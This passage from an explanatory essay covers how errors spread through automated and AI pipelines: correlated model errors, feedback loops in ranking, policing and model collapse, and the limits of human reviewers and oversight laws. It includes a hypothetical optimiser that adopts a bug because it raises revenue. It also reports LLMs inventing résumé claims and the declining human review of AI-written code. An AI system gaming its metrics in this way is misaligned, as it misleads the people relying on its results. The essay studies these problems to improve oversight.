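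*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) presents a theorem on error amplification among agents. Banu describes the theorem's qualitative predictions as consistent with published tests. This gives some support to the idea that unchecked agents are riskier, but not to any particular number.

The paper's best-supported finding is that a single agent's success rate predicts whether using several agents will help. Once a single agent completed about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more usually brought little or no improvement. This matters for pipeline design because replacing one fairly capable agent with several adds cost and new ways to fail, and the extra agents may not catch enough errors to make up for it.

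### When several models make the same error

Groups can also reduce errors by having several agents answer the same question and taking the majority answer. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they are wrong on the same questions, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their running sums and found that it only slightly increased the length of the lists the models could handle.

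*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows how shared errors limit the accuracy of a system that always gives one of its member models' answers, whether it chooses by vote or by another method. The system can't be right on a question that every model got wrong, so if that happens on 12% of questions, its accuracy can't exceed 88%.

Developers often look at how strongly two models' errors are correlated. Chen proves that the average of these pairwise correlations doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. A small example with three models and 100 questions shows why.

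| Models that are wrong | Questions in set A | Questions in set B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 |
| Only one (each of the three in turn) | 75 | 0 |
| Exactly two (each pair in turn) | 0 | 75 |
| All three | 25 | 0 |

In both sets, each model is wrong on 50 questions and each pair of models is wrong together on 25, so the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. A perfect method of choosing among the models' answers would get 75 questions right on set A and all 100 on set B. A majority vote would also get 75 right on set A, but only 25 on set B if the two models that are wrong give the same answer and outvote the one that is right. To tell which case applies, developers have to run all the models on the same questions with known answers and count how often they all fail.

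## When does a system's own output make its errors grow?

In a feedback loop, an error can return in later runs, whereas a chain of steps starts over with each new item.

Take the museum pipeline from earlier, which can use its own published errors as sources a month later. Let x(t) be the number of wrong facts in its database in month t. A share g of these carries forward to the next month, and each month also adds b new errors:

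x(t+1) = g × x(t) + b

If g is below 1, a fraction 1 − g of the old errors disappears each month. The total, x, settles where these losses equal the new errors, so (1 − g) × x = b, or x = b / (1 − g). If g is exactly 1, no errors disappear and the total rises by b every month. If errors produce further errors, g is above 1. For example, one wrong opening year might lead the pipeline to name the wrong museum as the oldest in town.

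The table starts from an error-free database and adds 10 new errors a month.

| Share carried forward (g) | Errors after 2 months | After 10 months | After 50 months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 100 | 500 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 21 | 159 | 11,600 | No limit |

In practice the growth stops when nearly every fact is wrong or somebody intervenes. After two months, a loop that settles is hard to tell from one that doesn't, because the totals for g = 0.9 and g = 1.1 differ by only two errors. Small changes in g matter most just below 1, where raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the long-run total from 100 to 200.

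The recovery model from the previous section has the same form, with g = 1 − e − r and b = e. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 20%, g is 0.79 and the share in error settles at 4.8%, as before. Feedback can lower the recovery rate, because the evidence that would have exposed an error now agrees with it. If the recovery rate fell to 2%, the share in error would settle at 33%.

### Clicks that train the ranker

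Many search engines learn from clicks, which are plentiful and easy to collect. But people mostly look at the top of the list, so a result gets clicks partly because it already ranks high. A ranker that treats every click as equal evidence of quality can keep a mediocre result at the top indefinitely.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, proposed weighting each click by the inverse of the chance that the searcher saw the result. If a searcher sees a result with probability p, a click on it counts as 1/p clicks. Here is an invented example with 1,000 searches:

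| Result | Position | Searchers who see it | Share of those who click | Clicks | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 20% | 180 | 200 |
| B | 5 | 30% | 40% | 120 | 400 |

Sorting by raw clicks ranks A first, although people who see B are twice as likely to want it. Next month's log will show the same lead for A, and collecting more of these clicks won't correct the ranking. The weighted count ranks B first.

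The method needs an estimate of p, the probability that a searcher sees a result, for each position. Joachims and his co-authors estimated it on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. If the same article gets a quarter as many clicks in position 10 as in position 1, searchers are about a quarter as likely to see it there. The smallest value they found was about 0.12 times the value for the top position, so the method counts a click there as roughly eight clicks at the top.

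They then trained one ranker on weighted clicks and another on raw clicks, using 21 days of logs. In a live test, they showed users lists that mixed results from both rankers and counted which ranker's results got more clicks. The ranker trained on weighted clicks won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102, a gap that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006).

The correction can fail on small datasets, where a few heavily weighted clicks can dominate. In Joachims and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected ranker did better when data were scarce. Underestimating a small p is also more harmful than overestimating it, because it inflates the weights. The correction can't help a good page that nobody ever sees, because the page has no clicks to weight.

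A much larger test gave a less encouraging result. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used logs that the Chinese search engine Baidu had released, with more than 1.2 billion search sessions and expert ratings for about 7,000 queries. They found a strong position bias. Correcting for it made their models better at predicting clicks but did not consistently improve the ranking by the experts' ratings.

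A random order scored 6.7 on a measure that rewards placing relevant pages near the top. The best model trained on clicks, which used no correction, scored 8.5. BM25, an old word-matching formula that does not learn from clicks, scored 9.5.

Hager and colleagues suggest several explanations. Experts and searchers may disagree about what is relevant. The clicks came from the first ten results, whereas the experts also rated pages from much further down, and only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Any of these could hide a real benefit, so I wouldn't conclude the correction is useless. But a team that installs it can't assume that better click predictions mean better rankings.

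Neither study repeatedly retrained a ranker on clicks on its earlier rankings. They show that the bias exists and that one round of correction can help, but they don't measure g.

### The bug that raised revenue

Clicks can also give a system a false measure of its overall performance. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Share of queries and revenue per search were two of Bing's main long-term goals.

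People searched more because their first search had failed. They clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements now looked useful beside the bad results.

Bing's staff recognised this as a fault. A program that ran the experiments and adopted whichever version earned more per user would have adopted the bug, and the buggy version would have become the baseline for later experiments. A test of a repair would then have shown revenue falling from 130 to 100, a loss of 23%, and the program would have rejected the repair. It might also have accepted further changes that made the search results worse, as long as each one raised revenue during its test.

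Kohavi and his co-authors split the number of queries per month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with two queries each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 raises the total to 22. If the user later gets annoyed and uses another search engine for some searches, sessions may fall to eight and the total to 17.6. A short experiment would measure only the initial increase.

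For this reason, Kohavi and colleagues recommend judging experiments mainly by sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session are harder to interpret, because a fall can mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. The paper gives no sessions figure for the faulty experiment and doesn't explain how staff found the bug, so we can't tell whether this measure exposed it. Sessions per user would at least have been a better measure of satisfaction than revenue, though a drop might have taken longer to appear than the rise in revenue.

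### Patrols and the records they produce

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where to send officers. Officers can discover crime only where they go, and their discoveries become the records for the next recommendation.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, a program draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching area and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

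If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn model does not reliably settle on an equal split of patrols. With one ball of each colour at the start, the share of patrols going to the first area can settle anywhere from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely, and chance in the early draws decides where it settles.

If the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, the second area's share of patrols approaches 100%. The researchers' goal was to patrol in proportion to crime, which would give the second area 52%. The shift can take a very long time, however. If each area starts with 100 balls, a rough calculation that ignores luck suggests that the second area will have twice as many balls as the first after about 300,000 discovered crimes.

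The drift was much faster in a simulation with data from Oakland, California, which compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents (609 and 379). The researchers used public health data to estimate the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, a much bigger difference than 11% against 10%. To imitate software that relies on recent records, they also gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day, so new discoveries had more influence. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

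The correction resembles the one for clicks. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the program discards 90% of the crimes they discover there. Suppose two areas each have a 10% chance of a discovery per visit. Over 1,000 days, 900 visits to the first produce 90 records, of which the program keeps nine. The second gets 100 visits and produces 10 records, of which the program discards 10%, so both areas end up with nine. Weighting the records would have the same effect without discarding any.

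Crimes that residents report also help, because residents can report them wherever the officers are. If reports and discoveries have equal weight in the Oakland example, the paper's formula gives the first area a long-run share of about 60%, close to the correct 57%. Information from outside the loop limits an error that would otherwise run away. But in the team's simulations, PredPol, a commercial policing program, remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports. Discarding records in the same way brought its predictions close to the correct rates on average, but they varied a lot between runs.

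All of this assumes that residents report crimes, and officers discover them, in proportion to how much crime there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and crime type, so their correction might fail in a real city. They also simulated the patrols rather than following a police force that used the software.

### Language models trained on their own text

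LLMs learn from text, much of it from the web, which now contains a lot of LLM-written text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the decline caused by training on model-generated text "model collapse". Early on, a model loses rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

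Rare cases can disappear through sampling alone. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence in 1,000. If a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none contains the expression. If the next model learns only from those sentences, it can't learn the expression, and neither can any model after it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of rounds of training before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

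Real models add errors of their own, because they can't represent every pattern and their training is imperfect. To test the combined effect, Shumailov and his co-authors trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text from Wikipedia. They then trained each new generation on a replacement dataset of the same size, written by the generation before. Performance declined, and by the ninth generation, the model responded to a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

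In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance declined only slightly. News coverage of model collapse often omits this result, which was in the original paper and became the centre of the dispute.

### What keeping the original data changes

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that replacing all the data every round is unrealistic, since old text mostly stays available when new text appears. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors increased when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new text was added to all the earlier data.

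In a control test, the researchers let the dataset grow at the same rate but filled it only with the latest model's text. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so the bigger dataset was only part of the explanation.

They also analysed a simple linear model in which the effect of each policy can be calculated exactly or given an upper limit. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so g is 1 and b is constant. When all the data remain, the newest batch is a tenth of the data by round 10 and adds about a hundredth as much squared error as the first. The old error stays, but the new error shrinks so quickly that the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's. The following totals are sums of these contributions, with the first round's error set to 1.

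| Rounds | Replace all data | Replace with a growing set of new text | Keep all data (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The experiments are less conclusive than the algebra. The largest language model had only 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the test did not show what happens to the variety in human writing. In a similar test with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

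### Three questions under one name

By 2025, part of the dispute was about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025), a paper on the term's conflicting definitions, points out that an early version of Shumailov and his co-authors' work defined two kinds of collapse and then proved a result that matched neither definition. Several claims that seem to contradict each other are about different questions.

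*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, errors need not grow without limit if developers keep the old data and each round has enough samples. This holds even when real data shrink to a tiny share of the total. The paper also constructs artificial cases that break the assumptions, where collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even if developers keep all the data.

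A model can also avoid collapse and still perform worse than if it had been trained on human text alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which keeping all the synthetic text had this effect. A developer who checks only whether performance is still falling would miss the loss.

The third question is whether more data still improve the model. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further improvement, while *ForTIFAI* (2025) cites a figure of 1% from related work. These results are compatible with a limit on the total error, because a model can stop improving without getting worse every round, much as the click-trained ranker did when it received more biased clicks. *ForTIFAI* also proposes a change to the training method and reports that it lets models tolerate at least 2.3 times as much synthetic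 data.

Developers who keep their older data therefore seem unlikely to face endless decline, but a permanent loss of quality or variety is a more realistic risk. The size of that loss is hard to predict from experiments in which one model trains the next, because in reality thousands of models draw on shared data and add to it. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) makes this point and cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or modified, though a page with one reworded paragraph could count towards that figure.

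### AI-written pages in search results

Training a system on old data does not protect it from AI-written pages if it looks up answers on today's web. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested such a system with 1,000 questions. For each question, they collected ten pages through Google and then added AI-written pages one at a time, up to 20. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the added pages by combining the original ones into articles designed to rank well, like the mass-produced pages that Google's spam policy covers. A ranker chose the top ten pages, and another copy of the model answered the question from them.

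At the end, AI-written pages made up 67% of the pool but about 80% of the top ten, whether BM25 or an LLM ranked them. They also received 82% to 87% of the citations. The share of correct answers hardly changed, staying at 68% with BM25 and rising from 68% to 70% with the LLM.

Accuracy held up partly because the new pages contained the correct answer more often, in 67% of cases compared with 52% for the originals, according to the study's AI grader. Still, the top ten had lost most of its independent evidence. If eight pages are rewrites of the same few sources, their agreement confirms very little, and a mistake in those sources can appear in all eight.

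Yu and colleagues also tested pages with deliberately wrong names and numbers. With BM25, these pages made up 24% of the top ten at their peak, when they were half of the pool, and 19% at the end. The LLM ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten. Even with BM25, the model that wrote the answers rarely cited them, and the share of correct answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

This experiment covers only the first generation of AI-written pages. They drew on the ten original pages or on none, never on earlier AI-written pages, so errors could not build up from one generation to the next. The result can't show whether accuracy would stay at 68% after five generations.

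### Loops in real use

The evidence from deployed systems covers parts of these loops. Growth over many rounds appears only in simulations and laboratory tests.

| Loop | Evidence from a deployed system | Evidence from simulations or laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks train a ranker | Position bias at two search engines; correction improved one of them | More clicks did not improve an uncorrected ranker |
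| An optimiser pursues revenue | At Bing, worse results raised queries and revenue | None; the program that keeps the bug is hypothetical |
| Patrols create crime records | None from Ensign and colleagues | Patrols concentrated on one area |
| Models train on model-written text | None from Shumailov or Gerstgrasser and their colleagues | Small models got worse when new text replaced the original data |
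| Search retrieves AI-written pages | Estimates that such pages are becoming more common | AI-written pages were over-represented in the top ten |

Operators can fill the gap more easily than outside researchers because they can retrain a system several times on its own output and count the errors after each round. If b stays constant, g is each increase divided by the previous one. For example, totals of 10, 19 and 27.1 rise by 9 and then by 8.1, so g is 0.9. The counts would have to come from a sample that the loop has not influenced, or the test would contain the same errors as the system.

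## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

A person who compares a pipeline's output with an independent source can correct an error before the next step uses it. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) measured how well this worked in a pipeline where an LLM rewrites résumés to suit job advertisements and then writes interview questions from the rewritten résumés. If the first step invents a qualification, the second may write a question about it.

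Takano paired ten invented résumés with two advertisements each. The pipeline processed every pair three times under each of three conditions, for 180 runs. The first condition used an ordinary prompt and no checks. The second used a prompt that strictly prohibited unsupported additions and exaggerations. The third used the ordinary prompt but paused after the rewriting step so that a reviewer could correct the résumé. An LLM from a different company then counted the claims that the original résumé didn't support.

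| Condition | Unsupported claims per résumé | Résumés with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no checks | 6.80 | 96.7% |
| Stricter prompt, no reviewer | 0.92 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary prompt, before review | 6.88 | 96.7% |
| Ordinary prompt, after review | 2.82 | 75.0% |

The reviewer removed 59% of the unsupported claims, while the stricter prompt reduced them by 86%. Of the 58 résumés that had at least one unsupported claim before review, only 14 (24%) had none afterwards. The reviewer also added an unsupported claim to a résumé that previously had none.

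How often the reviewer succeeded depended on the type of error.

| Type of unsupported claim | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Plausible extra from a prepared list, such as a certificate | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Exaggerated or altered fact | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifier, such as "basic" before a skill | 22 | 10 | 55% |
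| Other new claim | 244 | 111 | 55% |

The reviewer worked under good conditions, with a list of every true claim in each résumé, a fixed order for checking them, and sessions of no more than about two and a half hours. A lack of information therefore can't explain the missed errors. An invented name is obvious because the original résumés had no names, but a sentence that has lost the word "basic" still reads normally.

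The reviewer did much better on one kind of subtle error. Most advertisements asked for something that Takano knew was missing from the résumé, and in 47% of these cases the LLM claimed that the applicant had it. After review, this fell to 2%, or one case in 57, compared with 5% for the stricter prompt. The reviewer's last instruction was to check every requirement in the advertisement, which probably explains the better result.

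These results come from a single reviewer, Takano, so they can't show how much reviewers differ. Real résumés are also messier than invented ones. The LLM that counted the errors was right on 18 of 20 résumés in a manual check, but Takano also did that check.

Takano didn't test the stricter prompt and the reviewer together. If the reviewer removed 55% of the unsupported claims the stricter prompt left, about 0.4 per résumé would remain. The actual number may be higher, because most of the remaining errors were plausible new claims, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Takano suggests that the prompt would also cut the reviewer's work by 86%, but the reviewer would still have to read every résumé.

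### Human checkpoints and ordinary code

In a larger experiment that Takano cites, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had LLM agents carry out social science studies, from choosing a question to writing the paper. When the agents worked alone, 72 of 100 runs had a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a question that the data couldn't answer. A redesigned version with the same LLM had critical failures in 16 of 100 runs.

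The redesign added human checkpoints for the research question, the method and the decision to publish. It also used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate the results, rather than letting agents write their own code as the original agents had. Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies, 20 for each combination, to separate the effects of these two changes.

| Share of runs with a critical failure | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
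|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the LLM | 45% | 70% |

The checkpoints cut failures by about two-fifths in each row, which accounts for only part of the drop from 72% to 16%. The evidence for the checkpoints alone is weak, although the experiment gives strong evidence for the whole redesign. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 failed without them. If checkpoints had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

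A checkpoint can also stop a study that nobody can repair. In one run, the agents compared rural people who gained health insurance with city residents who did not. That comparison works only if the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and a statistical test showed that they hadn't. The LLM reviewers at first treated this as a minor problem, but the person at the final checkpoint refused to approve the paper.

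### Why a wrong suggestion is hard to reject

Takano's reviewer had a list of correct answers, but many reviewers have only the machine's answer and their own judgment, which makes automation bias more dangerous. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

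The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of images that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62% of the last 40 images and the very experienced ones on about 71%. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced group accepted most of the wrong suggestions and also rejected some of the correct ones.

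Automation bias can change where reviewers look, before they make a decision. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports another mammography study, in which wrong "no cancer" suggestions cut the share of cancers that the typical reader found from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in medicine, quotes an explanation from aviation research that an automated cue makes people less likely to put effort into finding other evidence or to consider all the evidence they have.

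Relying on a system that is usually right saves time, so the habit is partly reasonable. It also grows during periods without errors. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct invoices has learned that checking the original receipt is usually unnecessary, and may skip that check when an invoice is wrong.

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of physicians who had already taken a course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the course lasted 20 hours, and 44 physicians then diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them used. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free answers. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the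 harm.

### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even without a machine's suggestion, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed in that task rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

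One cause is that people learn to stop searching earlier when targets are rare. Answering "nothing here" quickly saves time and is nearly always right, so they sometimes move on before reaching the part of the image with the target.

Searchers may also demand stronger evidence before they call something a target when targets are rare. Suppose an odd phrase is ten times as common on wrong pages as on correct ones. If half of all pages are wrong, a page with that phrase has a 91% chance of being wrong. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 9%. A reviewer who has learned how rare errors are will sensibly pass more pages with odd phrases, and some of those pages will be wrong.

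Researchers disagree about which mechanism matters most. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early stopping does not explain the misses in searches where the display changes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. They tested 60 members of the public, comparing searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials. Each explanation could be partly right, since a bored person may both look less carefully and stop sooner.

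*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers as well as laboratory volunteers. Their targets can be much rarer than 1%. For example, screening finds about three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Reading text differs from searching an image, so the fourfold increase may not apply to a person checking web pages, but that person faces similar pressures to hurry and to expect to find nothing.

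Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors as a pipeline improves and errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 items and misses 10% of errors when half the items are wrong, but 40% when only 1% are wrong. The reviewer then misses 500 of 5,000 errors from the bad pipeline and 40 of 100 from the good one. Improving the pipeline is still well worth doing, since far fewer errors get through, but its owner can't assume that a reviewer who caught 90% of errors before the improvement will still do so afterward.

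Missed errors also lower estimates of the error rate. The earlier estimate of 1,000 wrong web pages a day assumed that the person reading the sample would notice all ten errors. A reviewer who misses 40% of them will find six and estimate only 600 wrong pages a day. A larger sample would make the estimate more stable but still too low.

### When a person makes the machine's answer worse

Reviewers can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

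On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
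|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who do only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling the AI.

This can be put as a formula. Suppose a machine gives the right answer with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. The review reduces errors only if

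(1 − a) × c > a × s

If the machine is right 95% of the time, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if c, the share of wrong answers corrected, is more than 19 times s, the share of right answers spoiled. For example, a reviewer might correct 60% of the wrong answers but spoil 4% of the right ones. In 1,000 answers, the reviewer would correct 30 of the machine's 50 errors and add 38 new ones, for a total of 58. With a machine that is right 70% of the time, the same reviewer would reduce the errors from 300 to 148.

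Reviewers who check against a reliable source can keep s close to zero. Takano's reviewer could only restore facts from the original résumé, and introduced an error into just one clean résumé. A radiologist who disagrees with a machine usually has no comparable source to check against.

The 2024 analysis is also limited as evidence about checkpoints. Many of the experiments gave people an AI adviser for the whole task rather than having them check a sample of finished work. The analysis compared the human-AI combination with whichever scored higher alone, the human or the AI. This is a strict test because, when their true abilities are close, the higher score partly reflects luck. The combination can also be the best legal option if the law doesn't allow the AI to decide alone.

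Newer systems show much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

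AutoAnalysis is itself a pipeline of AI agents that find the papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers, so its errors can propagate. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at the screening, review and extraction steps, which would reveal a serious fault but could easily miss an uncommon one. It is somewhat reassuring that the results closely match those of the earlier analysis, which people carried out.

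### Twice as much code per reviewer

Laboratory studies usually give people enough time for the task, but reviewers in a company may have to keep up with a pipeline whose output is growing. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The company reached the goal ten months later, when AI tools had written about 90% of pull requests.

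Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

These percentages don't show how much the amount of unreviewed code grew, so the table applies them to an imaginary 100 pull requests before the increase and 310 after it.

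| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading, so the figures don't show how many of the 146 a person really examined. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

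Automated reviews covered about 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% at the end, and the company eventually let some changes through without human approval. Automated review adds less protection than this coverage suggests if the AI that reviews the code makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it.

The usual measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to undo many more changes if a lot of the code had been obviously broken.

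The merge and revert rates are weaker evidence that code quality stayed the same. A stable merge rate can mean that the code is as good as before or that reviewers have become less strict. The revert rate counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. It would not include a dormant fault like the one at Knight Capital, or code that works but is hard to understand.

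A falling revert rate can also hide growth in the number of reverts. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 40% with heavy AI use, but the revert rate fell because all pull requests rose 80%.

Those results come from one company with generous AI budgets, and the evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed near 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, a rate that stayed steady, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may have caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without an explicit review, even though about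 two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Legislators often respond to the risks of automation by requiring a person to oversee it. The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they can do harm. Most of them assume that people can recognise and correct a system's errors, but the evidence suggests that people often can't. The requirement then gives officials a reason to adopt a system they would otherwise have to reject. If the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved the decision.

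Green's argument holds even if reviewers catch some errors. A reviewer who catches half of a system's errors improves the system. The harm comes when an agency treats the reviewer as proof that the system is safe and uses the system for decisions where the remaining errors are unacceptable. In Michigan, the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone through an investigator, so an investigator's sign-off was poor evidence that an accusation was sound.

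The European Union's AI Act reflects a more hopeful view of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or deciding on public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The article specifically lists automation bias as something they should remain aware of. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

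The strongest case for such a rule is that a person may notice when an unpredicted error produces a result that makes no sense, whereas an automatic gate can check only for faults that its designers thought of. People who challenge a decision also need someone with the authority to change it. Article 14 also addresses a gap like the one at Knight Capital, which had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system.

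Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest part of the requirement. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had 20 hours of training on AI, and seeing wrong answers still lowered their scores. A person with a stop button also needs enough time and evidence to know when to press it, as the Cloudflare outage showed.

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works. Green also proposes that the public then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. This is compatible with Article 14, because the word "effectively" means little unless someone measures how well the oversight works. The process would take time and money, and a small agency might find it hard to run a convincing test, but without one nobody knows whether the reviewers catch 90% of the errors or 20%.

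Developers sometimes add checkpoints before they have evidence that they work. In *meta-pipe*, Lin and Yeh (2026) describe a pipeline for reviewing medical research with five mandatory human decisions. They acknowledge that they have no validation data and that the checkpoints are better understood as a way to build trust than as proven improvements. A hospital that saw only the phrase "mandatory human oversight" might be more confident that the checkpoints work.

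### Deciding first, and other remedies

Making reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's can reduce automation bias, because they have to examine the evidence and any disagreement becomes visible. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others, which made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. The designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Staff at a company that introduces one may therefore look for ways around it.

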